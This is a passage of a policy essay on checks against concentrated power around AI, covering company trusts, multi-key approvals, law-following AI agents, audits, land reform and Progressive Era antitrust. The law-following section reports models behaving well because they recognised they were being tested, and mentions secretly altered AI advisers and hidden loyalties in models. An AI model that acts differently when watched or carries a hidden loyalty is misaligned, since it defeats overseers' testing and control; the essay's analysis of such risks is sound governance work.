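Appointment is also a problem, because when OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. They do have an outside reason to take the job seriously, since California's attorney general approved the restructuring on condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit. His office has confirmed to Aguilar and Bracy that it is still investigating OpenAI.

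### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in the company, but a special class of stock lets them elect a majority of its board. They choose their own successors, which makes it harder for management to appoint its friends. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

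Amodei presents the trust as an example of the separation of powers that AI companies need, and wants the industry to look for mechanisms that go further. The trust has not faced a public fight like OpenAI's, so it is hard to judge how it would perform in one. It is better protected against financial conflicts of interest than OpenAI's old board was, but it would face the same difficulty if most staff and investors sided with a chief executive its directors had dismissed.

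A trust of this kind would make Keyland safer if it could reopen accounts. It would satisfy the procedural reading of freedom from domination if its rules were public and reliable, but not the democratic reading, because residents would have no part in choosing the trustees.

### Three keys

Boards mostly choose executives and approve large plans, so they can't watch every change to a model. A company could also require several people to approve its riskiest actions, such as retraining a model to obey someone new or running it without its safeguards. Each approver would hold a digital key, and the system would not proceed unless all of them used their keys.

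Suppose there are three approvers, and a would-be dictator has a 10 percent chance of capturing each one, through bribes, threats or friendship. If the chances are independent, he captures all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But one event could capture all of them together. The same person might gain the power to appoint all three, or they might all rely on the same AI adviser, which he has secretly altered. If such an event has a 5 percent chance of happening, the probability that all three fail becomes

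0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

That is about fifty times as high. Honest approvers also make mistakes. If each one wrongly refuses 5 percent of good requests, independently of the others, the company refuses 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, of them.

| Approvals required | Bad request succeeds, independent capture | Bad request succeeds, with a shared cause | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
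| One of one | 10% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.1% | 14.3% |
| All four | 0.01% | 5.0% | 18.5% |

A fourth key would barely reduce the risk of capture, because it wouldn't make the shared cause less likely, and it would block more good requests. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce the risk with three keys from 5.1 to 2.6 percent without blocking any more good requests. The approvers should therefore have different appointers, employers and AI advisers. If the company can't tolerate losing a seventh of its good requests, it can accept any two of the three keys, though this would make the risk of capture somewhat higher.

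Stopping and starting can require different numbers of approvals. It makes sense to let any one approver halt a new training run but require all three to resume it. Stopping a service that people depend on is often more dangerous than restarting it, so Keyland's company should need several approvals to close an account and perhaps only one to reopen it.

### Courts with an off switch

With fully autonomous weapons, Amodei worries most about governments, since a drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject. He suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch". Developers could also train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight. He would ban any use of such weapons against a country's own population.

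Judges who held an off switch for an army might be frightened of disarming their country and hesitate to use it, and a foreign enemy would have a strong reason to bribe them or hack the switch. Madison had similar doubts about giving a president an absolute veto over laws. He thought the president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A switch that stopped only domestic operations would still be useful against a coup and would do less damage in a war abroad.

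The court also has to find out about the abuse in time, and its order has to reach the machines. If the president's staff run the communication system, the president can keep the order from getting through.

### AI that puts the law above its commander

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to follow the law. Such an agent would refuse its boss's illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Older proposals required programmers to translate a few laws into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so an agent could look up the relevant law, reason about it and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

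O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without giving them the rights of a person. They would also bar agents from certain government jobs unless someone shows that the agents rigorously follow the law, much as the FBI and the armed forces turn away people with serious criminal records. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) lists more ways to enforce these duties, including rules that would void an AI agent's unlawful contracts or official decisions.

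The case for acting in advance is strongest in government, where victims often can't sue afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine of a prisoner who insulted a guard. Losing the medicine permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, he can't sue it, because US civil rights law doesn't count it as a person. The state is immune and the medical staff were deceived, so he has nobody left to hold responsible.

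*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. The scholars disagreed about whether lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than they deter its human officials.

It is less certain whether anyone can build such an agent. Hernandez Delgado accepts the legal half of the proposal, pointing out that Spanish and British law already impose duties on investment funds that are not legal persons. But she doubts the technical half, because in experiments capable models have recognised that researchers were testing them and behaved well for that reason. An agent could therefore pass a test of lawfulness and then break the law when nobody was watching. She recommends tests designed to catch this, along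 with monitoring and limits on what the agent can do after its release.

The agent could also follow the wording of a law and defeat its purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that if developers train it to follow the purpose instead, they again have to teach it human values, which the proposal was meant to avoid. The Cambridge workshop also raised the opposite worry, that an agent might apply the law too strictly. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and a weapon too cautious about the laws of war might refuse a lawful target and endanger allied soldiers.

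An AI agent that follows the law perfectly can still do harm that the law permits. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when a person does them but become harmful when AI does them at enormous speed and scale. For example, US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it in bulk. An AI could use that data to profile every critic of the government without breaking the law, which is one reason Amodei wants Congress to close this loophole.

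A leader who had packed the courts could get his orders declared legal. Some human soldiers would still refuse out of conscience, but a law-following AI might not. Law-following AI can therefore help protect a constitution that still has independent judges, but it can't replace them, because the law it follows has to come from a source the commander doesn't control.

### Checks between companies and the state

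Amodei doubts that either companies or governments can safely have full control of AI, so he wants each to check the other. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

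He would limit this blocking power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. Without these limits, a government could block a company's models to punish it for refusing to help spy on the government's critics. But none of the four tests covers whom a model obeys, and a power to block releases does little about a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a more elaborate system, modelled on Madison's division of power between national and state governments. A few central bodies, such as an oversight agency that could demand documents, would have strong powers. The proposal would bar AI from deciding criminal sentences or asylum claims. Local communities could refuse an AI system in their area, and any authority to let AI make decisions would expire unless renewed. Expiry dates are particularly useful for emergency powers,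 because a government that wants to keep those powers has to ask again.

They also recommend that humans be able to override AI in important decisions. This may achieve little, because an official can't check an AI system if all she knows about the case comes from that system. In one of their own examples, a fraud-detection system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to object because the staff they dealt with relied on the system's unexplained results.

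A public commission with seats on company boards, as in the Sanders bill, would check each company from within, but the commission itself would need oversight. A single public project that ran all advanced AI would also need oversight, because no rival developer would be left to expose its abuses.

### Who pays the auditor?

American governments have gone further in adopting outside audits than any other check. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

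The federal version is voluntary but takes effect sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined a White House accord in September 2026 and agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

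Neither scheme has a track record yet, but there is good evidence about auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

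AI audits could work in the same way, with a public body choosing the auditors and every large developer paying into the fund. Measuring smoke is easier than finding a secret loyalty in a model, so auditors would also need access to the model's weights, its training records and logs of who has given it instructions. Someone other than the chief executive would have to receive their findings and be able to act on them, because the chief executive could be the one planning a coup.

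### Too slow, or only on paper?

Critics can say that checks like these would be too slow for AI. A country whose generals need three signatures before they act might lose a war to a country that can act faster. Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that their own design could turn into "governance theater", with many committees and few decisions.

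A check that takes years to set up can still be quick to use. Approvers need to act only when someone wants to change whom an AI system obeys or remove its safeguards, which should be rare. Once they have approved the rules for a missile defence system, it can fire in milliseconds without consulting them. A law-following AI agent can refuse an illegal order as fast as it could have carried it out. South Korea's parliament could end martial law in one night because the constitution already let a majority of its members do so.

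The complaint that these checks exist only on paper is harder to answer, and OpenAI's old board is good evidence for it. But the board lost because the company needed its employees. If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work, 700 resignations would have mattered much less, and the outcome would have depended on who could give the AI instructions. Formal rights over AI systems, whether held by a court or a dictator, become more important as employees, soldiers and officials lose the power to refuse.

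Madison distrusted written limits on power, which people could ignore. A technical lock that requires three keys to retrain a model is harder to ignore, as long as nobody can copy the model to a computer without the lock. Companies and governments are also more likely to accept the lock while they still need staff who can threaten to leave if their employer refuses it.

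## Does spreading ownership spread control?

Courts, boards and digital keys limit what powerful people can do with an AI system. Some political thinkers would rather spread property widely so that no one becomes that powerful. They believe that owning something protects people in a way that a government payment can't. History only partly supports them. Tenants who came to own their land usually escaped their landlords' control, but small shareholders have rarely gained much say over companies.

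### Why property might protect people better than income

James Harrington argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that whoever owns the land will eventually govern. He reasoned that hungry people serve whoever feeds them, so a landowner who feeds a whole people rules them. In his account, a man who owns about three-quarters of the land is an absolute monarch, but if a few nobles own that much, the king has to share power with them. A republic needs land divided so widely that no small group can outweigh everyone else.

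Harrington didn't expect land to stay divided by itself, so he wanted a permanent limit on how much anyone could own. He set it at land worth £2,000 a year, which he calculated would leave at least 5,000 owners. Besides limiting ownership, he wanted public offices to rotate and a ballot that let citizens vote without fear of an enemy or embarrassment in front of a friend.

The economist James Meade revived the argument because of automation. Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, gave a formula for the share of all income that goes to a rich group:

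i = p(1 − q) + lq

A group's share of national income is the average of its share of earnings and its share of property income, weighted by how much of national income each type makes up. In Britain in 1959, the richest 5 percent received about 66 percent of property income but only 17 percent of earnings. If earnings made up 85 percent of national income, this group would get 24 percent of the total. If automation cut earnings to 20 percent of national income and the group's shares of each type stayed the same, it would get 56 percent.

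Taxes and benefits could correct this, but Meade thought they would not change who held power. Someone without savings has to keep an employer or an official satisfied, while someone with savings can defy either for as long as the money lasts. Meade therefore preferred a "property-owning democracy", in which everyone owns a moderate amount and work becomes more of a choice.

The philosopher John Rawls adopted Meade's term "property-owning democracy" and contrasted this system with welfare-state capitalism, which may pay generous benefits but lets a few people own most productive property. O'Neill's *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* illustrates the difference with a society in which a small elite makes all decisions about investment and production. Even if the government then equalised everyone's income, the elite would still decide what jobs existed.

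O'Neill is less convinced by Rawls's claim that concentrated property also gives its owners control of politics. Donation limits and public funding for parties might prevent that, as they do in Ebbland. In *Property-Owning Democracy and the Demands of Justice*, Williamson and O'Neill add that philosophers in the republican tradition, to which Pettit belongs, have developed their own arguments for spreading property.

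Meade's plan has a weakness that matters for AI. He expected people to pool their property in insurance companies and investment trusts, where specialists would choose the investments. Citizens would hold the cash-flow rights, and the specialists would hold most of the control rights. A citizen could afford to leave a bad job, but she would have no more influence over companies than the citizens in O'Neill's example have over their elite.

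### Tenants who became owners

After the Second World War, the United States promoted land reform in East Asia to compete with communist promises of land for the poor. The governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made landlords sell most of their land, then resold it cheaply to the tenants who farmed it. The figures for Japan and Taiwan come from *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025), and those for South Korea from Kim and Lee (2025).

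| Country | Main transfers | Farmland worked by tenants before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1947–49 | 46 percent | 10 percent |
| South Korea | 1945–48 and from 1950 | Over 70 percent | Almost none |
| Taiwan | 1953 | 41 percent | 10 percent |

In Japan, about 38 percent of farmland changed hands. Local landlords could keep one hectare, and absentee landlords had to sell everything. Very high inflation then wiped out most of the price tenants had to pay. Local commissions ran the transfers, and their elected members were five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land.

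These reforms transferred both cash-flow rights and control rights. Korean tenants had given their landlords 55 to 60 percent of their crop, according to Shin's *Land Reform in Korea 1950*. As owners, they could keep the harvest, apart from taxes and payments for the land, and no landlord could evict them for displeasing him. The economic benefits are more disputed. *The Fable of Land Reform* finds that farm productivity in Japan grew least where the government had transferred the most land. But a reform can free tenants from their landlords without raising yields.

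Receiving land didn't free tenants from the state. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, kept the island under martial law until 1987, and authoritarian governments ruled South Korea for most of the same period. Chiang and colleagues find that in places where more tenants had received land, the Kuomintang won more votes in the 1970s and in 1980, and people were more hostile to opposition parties.

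Land reform also helped Japan's conservative parties. In places where the share of households receiving land was one standard deviation higher, or about 25 percentage points, these parties won about 1.5 percentage points more of the vote in 1955. Chiang and colleagues think that people who had gained property wanted political stability to protect it. Gratitude probably doesn't explain the result, since the Socialists had supported the reform and led the government for part of it. The same wish for stability helped a dictatorship in Taiwan, but in Japan the new owners could still vote the government out.

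*On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) explores how an autocrat can use land reform to increase his own power. It cites evidence from Latin America that dictatorships redistribute land more often than democracies do.

### Mexico's farmers and the ruling party

Mexico went further than most countries in redistributing land, but it gave the recipients only limited control over it. After its revolution, the government gave more than half the country's surface area to peasant communities, in communal farms called *ejidos*. Members could farm a plot and leave it to an heir, but until 1992 they couldn't legally sell it, rent it out or use it as security for a loan, and they could lose it if they stopped farming it.

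Private banks had little reason to lend to farmers who could offer no security, so farmers turned to state banks for credit. They turned to officials for water and fertiliser. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed for seven decades, controlled both the banks and the officials, so families who had depended on landlords came to depend on the party instead.

*Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* (Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues, 2016) compares Mexican states from 1917 to 1992. The government distributed more land in election years and where rural unrest was more likely. Support for the ruling party, the PRI, declined more slowly in states that had received more land. Albertus and colleagues argue that the PRI gave peasants restricted rights to the land because this made them dependent on the party.

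Farmers' gratitude could also explain the slower decline. But research cited by Chiang and colleagues finds that when Mexican farmers later received full property rights, they moved towards a more pro-market party. That fits the idea that some had supported the PRI because they depended on it, though full ownership may also have changed what they wanted from a government.

### How Chile freed voters without moving land

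Chile weakened its landlords' political power in 1958 by changing the ballot. Many farm workers, known as *inquilinos*, lived on the estates where they worked. Until then, parties had printed their own ballots, so a worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot, and his landlord could easily find out.

*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why landlords could use this knowledge. A landlord can't watch how hard each worker works, so he offers better conditions than the worker would find elsewhere and threatens to dismiss him if the harvest is poor. Because the worker would lose those conditions, the landlord can use the same threat to control his vote. A party can then buy votes more cheaply from the landlord than from the voters.

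In May 1958 a law introduced a single official ballot paper listing every party, which made the vote secret. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. If landlords had been controlling votes, the right-wing parties they favoured should have lost the most support where *inquilinos* were most common.

| Municipalities | Change in right-wing vote, 1957 to 1965 |
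|---|---|
| Fewer *inquilinos* than the median | Down 16.2 percentage points |
| More *inquilinos* than the median | Down 30.3 percentage points |

The right was losing support everywhere, so the best rough measure of the reform's effect is the 14.1-point difference. In Colchagua, a province dominated by large estates, the right-wing vote fell from 70.2 to 22.5 percent. Before the reform, municipalities with more *inquilinos* voted more heavily for the right, even after Baland and Robinson controlled for fixed differences between municipalities. By 1965 this link had disappeared. Some of the estimates are less certain when Baland and Robinson allow for separate trends in each province, and the effect was weaker in the 1961 election.

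Bellemare's *Land and Politics* quotes a later study by the same two economists, which found that land prices fell by about 26 percent where *inquilinos* had been common. Buyers had apparently been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land.

So Chile gave workers a control right, control of their own votes, without redistributing property. Landlords could still sack them. Baland and Robinson point out that employers who can't see how someone votes can still punish what they can see, such as joining a union or a protest.

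### Vouchers and how quickly people sold them

Russia tried to make its citizens shareholders quickly. From October 1992 the government gave nearly everyone, about 148 million people, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could exchange it for shares in a state company, put it in an investment fund or sell it. Within a few months, traders were buying vouchers for about half their face value, while inflation was also sharply reducing the rouble's value.

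Many people needed money, and few could judge what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. Some voucher funds lost or stole what people had put in. Other people used their vouchers to buy shares in the companies where they worked. Most companies chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51 percent of the voting shares cheaply, so workers often had great power on paper.

Managers decided who kept a job, so they could pressure workers to sell them their shares or vote as they were told. Over the next few years, managers and outside investors bought up much of what workers had owned. Vouchers were one cause of Russia's extreme concentration of wealth, but some of the largest fortunes came from auctions in 1995, in which well-connected banks acquired state holdings in oil and metals companies.

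### Owning the company you work for

Employees might keep shares for longer if a trust held them, but under a typical US employee stock ownership plan, management keeps most of its control while workers build up wealth. The trust acquires shares for the staff, who receive their value when they leave or retire. At a company that isn't on the stock market, employees must get a vote on a few big decisions, such as a merger. The trustee usually votes for directors on their behalf, and the existing board often chooses the trustee.

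United Airlines gave its staff more say. In 1994 many of them accepted pay cuts in return for 55 percent of the company, and employees got three of the twelve board seats. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2002 and the shares became worthless, so staff lost savings when their jobs were also in danger.

The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country have kept ownership spread for decades. Each worker who joins pays in capital and gets one vote, however much capital she has. She gets her money back when she leaves but can't sell her vote or her place to an investor. The members elect the body that appoints the managers. Many people who work for Mondragon's companies, especially abroad, aren't members and have no vote.

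Some writers now recommend employee ownership because of AI. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* warns that workers without a stake in the machines that replace them will become serfs, and suggests giving them shares, stock options or profit-based pay. All three would give workers money, but options and profit-based pay carry no votes, so workers could receive them and still have no say over the machines. The Next System Project's *Who owns the robots* similarly objects that basic income would make citizens "co-beneficiaries" of the economy without letting them help run it.

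Employee ownership also covers only employees. An AI company worth a trillion dollars may have a few thousand staff, who are already among the people gaining most from AI. Giving them more shares would not help a call-centre worker whose job their product has replaced.

### Sweden's attempt to share control

In 1976 Sweden's main trade union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner that was meant to cover the whole economy. Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to funds run by the unions. If a company's yearly profits equalled 10 percent of its market value, it would issue new shares worth 2 percent of that value every year, and the funds would own half of it after about 35 years.

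Meidner's plan would have moved both income and control, and business owners fought it fiercely. The law parliament passed in 1983 was much weaker. Five regional funds bought shares on the stock market with money from a profits tax and a payroll levy. Each fund could not hold 8 percent or more of the votes in any listed company, though it could pass half of its votes to the company's local union.

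A new centre-right government abolished the funds in the early 1990s, when they still owned only a few percent of the market. Few people defended them, perhaps partly because individual workers had no shares to lose. Russian citizens, by contrast, owned something they could sell but had no organisation to help them use it.

### Why some ownership stayed spread

The cases differ most in whether people could sell what they received and whether it came with a say.

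| Case | What people received | Could they sell it? | What happened to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Income from a plot and control of it | Yes, within legal limits | Landlords lost their hold, and voters could still remove governments |
| South Korea, Taiwan | Income from a plot and control of it | Yes, within legal limits | Landlords lost their hold, but authoritarian governments stayed |
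| Mexico | Use of a plot, with restrictions | No, until 1992 | The ruling party took the landlords' place |
| Chile, 1958 | A secret vote and no property | Not effectively | Landlords lost control of votes but not of jobs |
| Russia | A voucher for shares | Yes, at once | Managers and investors gained control |
| Typical US employee plan | Savings and a few votes | Usually only on leaving | Management kept most of its control |
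| Mondragon | Profits and an equal vote | Not to outsiders | Members elect the body that appoints managers |
| Sweden | Shares held by regional funds | No | Parliament closed the funds before they had much control |

Limits on resale can protect small owners or trap them. Harrington's limit applied to buyers, so a poor farmer could sell but a rich neighbour couldn't buy up the county. Mexico's ban applied to sellers and took away their easiest way of borrowing or leaving. Japan capped holdings and, from 1952, required official approval for farmland sales. Local committees that included elected farmers handled much of the approval process. A limit on buyers would have suited Russia better than a ban on sales, because people who needed money for food could still have raised some by selling.

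Ending the ban needn't lead to a rush of sales. Spectre's *Mexico’s Ejido Experiment* reports that later reforms gave farmers formal titles but largely failed to turn the *ejidos* into land open for public sale.

New owners also need credit from someone who doesn't want their property. A farmer who has a bad harvest and can borrow only from her old landlord may soon be his tenant again. In Mexico, farmers could borrow from the state, but then they had to stay on good terms with the party that ran it. Several competing lenders, or a public bank with fixed rules, would have left them freer.

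All of this requires a state that can enforce the rules against rich people. In the Philippines, powerful landowners influenced politicians and weakened the land reform laws, as Chiang and colleagues note. Land reform worked in Japan under American occupation, and in Taiwan under a party that had arrived from the mainland and had no obligations to the local landlords. Neither is a comfortable model for AI, because a government strong enough to take shares from the largest AI companies may also be strong enough to dominate its citizens. Such a government should be subject to courts and elections before it takes any shares.

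### Would universal investment accounts share control of AI?

A universal capital account gives every citizen investments. A 2025 US law provides $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money is invested in funds that track US shares and is mostly locked until the child is 18. Anthropic's proposed accounts would cover all working-age adults.

Sam Altman once suggested something much larger, an annual tax of 2.5 percent of large companies' market value, paid in shares. Gardels describes the idea in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* and suggests using such shares to build up savings accounts for everyone, since the richest tenth of Americans now own 93 percent of all shares. If the companies paid the tax every year and nobody sold the shares, citizens would own half of each company after about 28 years.

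Accounts like these would make people more independent, as Meade hoped, if they grew large enough to live on for a while. They might not stay equal, however. Meade's formula for how fast a person's property grows is

k = S(E + VK) / K

Suppose a worker has $100,000 in property that returns 4 percent a year, earns a $50,000 salary, and saves a tenth of her total income. She saves $5,400 a year, so her property grows by 5.4 percent. A man with $100 million gets a 6 percent return and saves 60 percent of it, so his property grows by 3.6 percent and she slowly catches up. If AI takes her job and she still saves a tenth of her income, her growth rate drops to 0.4 percent while his stays the same. Wages are one of the main forces that keep wealth from concentrating, so without them accounts would need regular new contributions, or heavy taxes on large fortunes and inheritances, to stay roughly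 equal.

Control would be even harder to spread. Most small savers own shares through funds, and the fund manager normally votes. The three largest US fund managers already cast about a quarter of the votes at big American companies. Some managers now let investors choose between a few voting policies, but universal accounts that used the same funds would mainly give these managers more votes.

Spreading ownership would barely affect the control of founders with special shares. If a government divided the public's shares in the earlier example equally among the population, the founders would still have 53 percent of the votes.

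Even with one vote per share, millions of tiny shareholders might not outvote the founders. If the founders held 10 percent of the shares and only a tenth of the remaining shares voted, the founders would cast 10 votes for every 9 cast by everyone else. Spreading the other shares could make the founders more secure, because a rival with a large block would be more likely than small shareholders to turn up and vote against them.

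Land is different because each plot can be farmed separately. A family with two hectares can grow rice whatever its neighbours do, but someone who owns a millionth of a data centre can't run her share on its own. *The robustness critique of property-owning democracy* raises a related problem for Meade and Rawls, arguing that capital keeps its value only as part of a productive process, so governments can't simply distribute it. The closest AI equivalent to a plot of land is a small open-weight model on a person's own computer.

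People can still share control of something they can't divide. In the 1930s, American farmers without electricity formed cooperatives, borrowed from a new federal agency and built their own power lines. These cooperatives now serve around 42 million people. Each member has one vote and can't sell it. A cooperative could also own a data centre and let its members choose which models to run and on what terms. But turnout in electric cooperatives' board elections is often below 10 percent, so a small group can run a cooperative for years without much challenge.

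In Keyland, equal non-voting shares left residents at the company's mercy. Suppose each resident instead had one unsellable vote in the company. Residents could then remove directors who closed accounts unfairly. They would need to vote on paper or through a system the company didn't run. Otherwise the company could see who had voted against the directors, just as Chile's landlords could once see how their workers voted. A majority of owners could still vote to keep an unpopular neighbour's account closed, so she would need a court that could reopen it.

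## What did the Progressive Era's mix of remedies achieve?

Between 1887 and 1920, mostly during the Progressive Era, the United States tried redistribution and deconcentration at the same time. Reformers regulated railroads, broke up monopolies, let voters elect senators and taxed high incomes and large estates. The reforms gave the public some lasting checks on big companies, but a lasting fall in inequality came only with the Depression and the Second World War. In the same years as the reforms, Southern states took the vote away from most of their Black citizens.

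### The country around 1900

Many Americans depended on a company they couldn't avoid. A wheat farmer often had only one railroad within reach, and it could charge him more than a larger shipper paid for the same trip. By 1906, seven groups of investors controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

Manufacturers were also merging into giant firms known as trusts. The economist Mordecai Kurz writes in Project Syndicate that more than 2,000 firms combined into 157 between 1895 and 1904. He estimates that monopoly profits peaked at 31 percent of corporate income in the Gilded Age.

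The largest trust was U.S. Steel, which the banker J.P. Morgan put together in 1901. Its defenders said it would make steel more efficiently. Reback, in *Merger for Monopoly*, used share prices to test this claim. A more efficient U.S. Steel would have hurt its competitors, so their shares should have fallen when Morgan announced the merger. They rose, which suggests that investors expected U.S. Steel to raise prices across the industry.

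The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that the richest 1 percent of Americans owned about 45 percent of private wealth in 1910. Rich people could also buy political influence directly. State legislatures chose US senators, so a company or a rich candidate had to win over only a few dozen lawmakers. In 1900 the copper magnate William Clark resigned from the Senate after a committee found that his supporters had bribed Montana's legislators, but the legislature elected him again the next year.

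Companies could also give money to national campaigns. According to *From Plutocracy to Progressivism* (Baker, Frydman and Hilt, 2014), an early draft of a later paper, Standard Oil and Morgan each gave $250,000 in 1896 to elect William McKinley, the Republican candidate for president. His campaign raised at least $3.5 million, while the Democrats had just over $400,000. Over the next four years, while the trusts were forming, his government brought only three antitrust suits.

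### What the reforms targeted

The main federal reforms dealt with market power, political power, and income and wealth.

| Measure | Main target | What it changed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | Railroads | Created a federal commission to regulate them | The commission had no clear power to set rates |
| Sherman Act, 1890 | Monopolies | Banned monopolizing and restraints of trade | Presidents could choose not to enforce it |
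| Hepburn Act, 1906 | Railroads | Let the commission set maximum rates | Courts could overrule the commission |
| Tillman Act, 1907 | Company money in politics | Banned corporate gifts to federal campaigns | Rich owners could still give their own money |
| Income tax, 1913 | High incomes | Taxed incomes above $3,000 at 1 to 7 percent | The top rate applied only above $500,000 |
| Seventeenth Amendment, 1913 | The Senate | Let voters elect senators | States still largely decided who could vote |
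| Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Acts, 1914 | Mergers and unfair competition | Limited share purchases and shared directors, and created a regulator | Companies could still buy a rival's factories |
| Estate tax, 1916 | Inherited fortunes | Taxed estates above $50,000 at 1 to 10 percent | People could give most of their money away before they died |
| Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | Men's control of elections | Gave women the vote in every state | Southern states still kept most Black women from voting |

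Some of these measures depended on others. Congress passed an income tax in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down a year later, so reformers first needed a constitutional amendment. In 1909, a Senate still chosen by state legislatures approved the Sixteenth Amendment 77 to 0, so reformers didn't need direct Senate elections to get it through. The vote was unanimous partly because some conservatives expected the states to reject the amendment.

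Antitrust law depended most on who was president. In September 1901 an anarchist fatally shot President McKinley, and Theodore Roosevelt, who had a record of confronting big business, succeeded him. Baker and colleagues used the shooting to measure how much McKinley was worth to large companies. Share prices fell by 6.2 percent on average, and the shares of likely antitrust targets fell by another 2.4 percent. They recovered when McKinley's doctors announced that he would live, then fell again when his condition worsened.

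Companies linked to McKinley's biggest donors lost no more than others. Investors apparently valued his reluctance to enforce the Sherman Act, a policy that helped all trusts, not just those that had paid for his campaign. In the published version of the study, *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, Baker and colleagues (2023) conclude that Roosevelt changed antitrust policy without new legislation, by enforcing the eleven-year-old Sherman Act more aggressively.

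Roosevelt relied on rich donors too. Many of the people who had paid for McKinley's campaigns also paid for Roosevelt's in 1904. Congress passed the Tillman Act after investigators found that life insurance companies had secretly given their policyholders' money to the Republicans.

Giving women political power through the vote also affected redistribution, because it changed who received public services. The economist Grant Miller found in 2008 that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent as states adopted women's suffrage, because politicians responded by spending more on public health.

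### How Rockefeller got richer after the breakup

In the late nineteenth century Standard Oil controlled as much as 90 percent of US capacity for refining oil into kerosene for lamps. In 1899 the owners of nineteen oil companies exchanged their shares for shares in Standard Oil of New Jersey. That company could then run the group as one business. Its largest shareholder, John D. Rockefeller, held about a quarter of the shares.

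The Justice Department sued Standard Oil in 1906, and federal judges in Missouri ruled against the company after a 15-month trial, according to ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*. Their order in *United States vs. Standard Oil Company of New Jersey and Others* (U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri) barred the parent company from voting its shares in the subsidiaries, directing them or collecting dividends from them. The parent therefore lost both its control rights and its cash-flow rights, but it could give the subsidiaries' shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The judges also banned some obvious ways of reuniting the group, such as giving the shares to a common trustee or agreeing on prices.

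The Supreme Court upheld the order against Standard Oil in May 1911 but gave the company at least six months to comply instead of thirty days. It also dropped a ban on the company trading across state lines in the meantime, because cutting off the oil could have seriously harmed the public. The country depended on Standard Oil so heavily that the judges couldn't safely use one of their strongest threats against it.

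The group split into 34 companies, including the ancestors of ExxonMobil and Chevron. When the parent's shareholders began trading their new shares, prices rose sharply. Time's *Business & Finance* attributed the rise to buyers realising that the group had understated its properties' value by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Rockefeller was worth about $300 million when the court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil and more than $900 million by the end of 1913, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. Roosevelt joked that Wall Street must now be praying for another dissolution. Rockefeller's fortune rose from a little under 1 percent of US output to a little over 2 percent, roughly the fraction Amodei uses to measure Gilded Age inequality. Rockefeller reached that level only after the government had broken up his company.

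It isn't clear that the breakup caused the gain, because Americans were also buying cars and the price of gasoline rose from 9.5 to 17 cents a gallon between October 1911 and January 1913. Independence may also have helped the new companies innovate. Managers at Standard Oil's headquarters had thought it foolhardy to use a new refining process on a large scale, though it more than doubled the gasoline from each barrel of oil. Standard Oil of Indiana approved the process after the split, and other refiners later licensed it.

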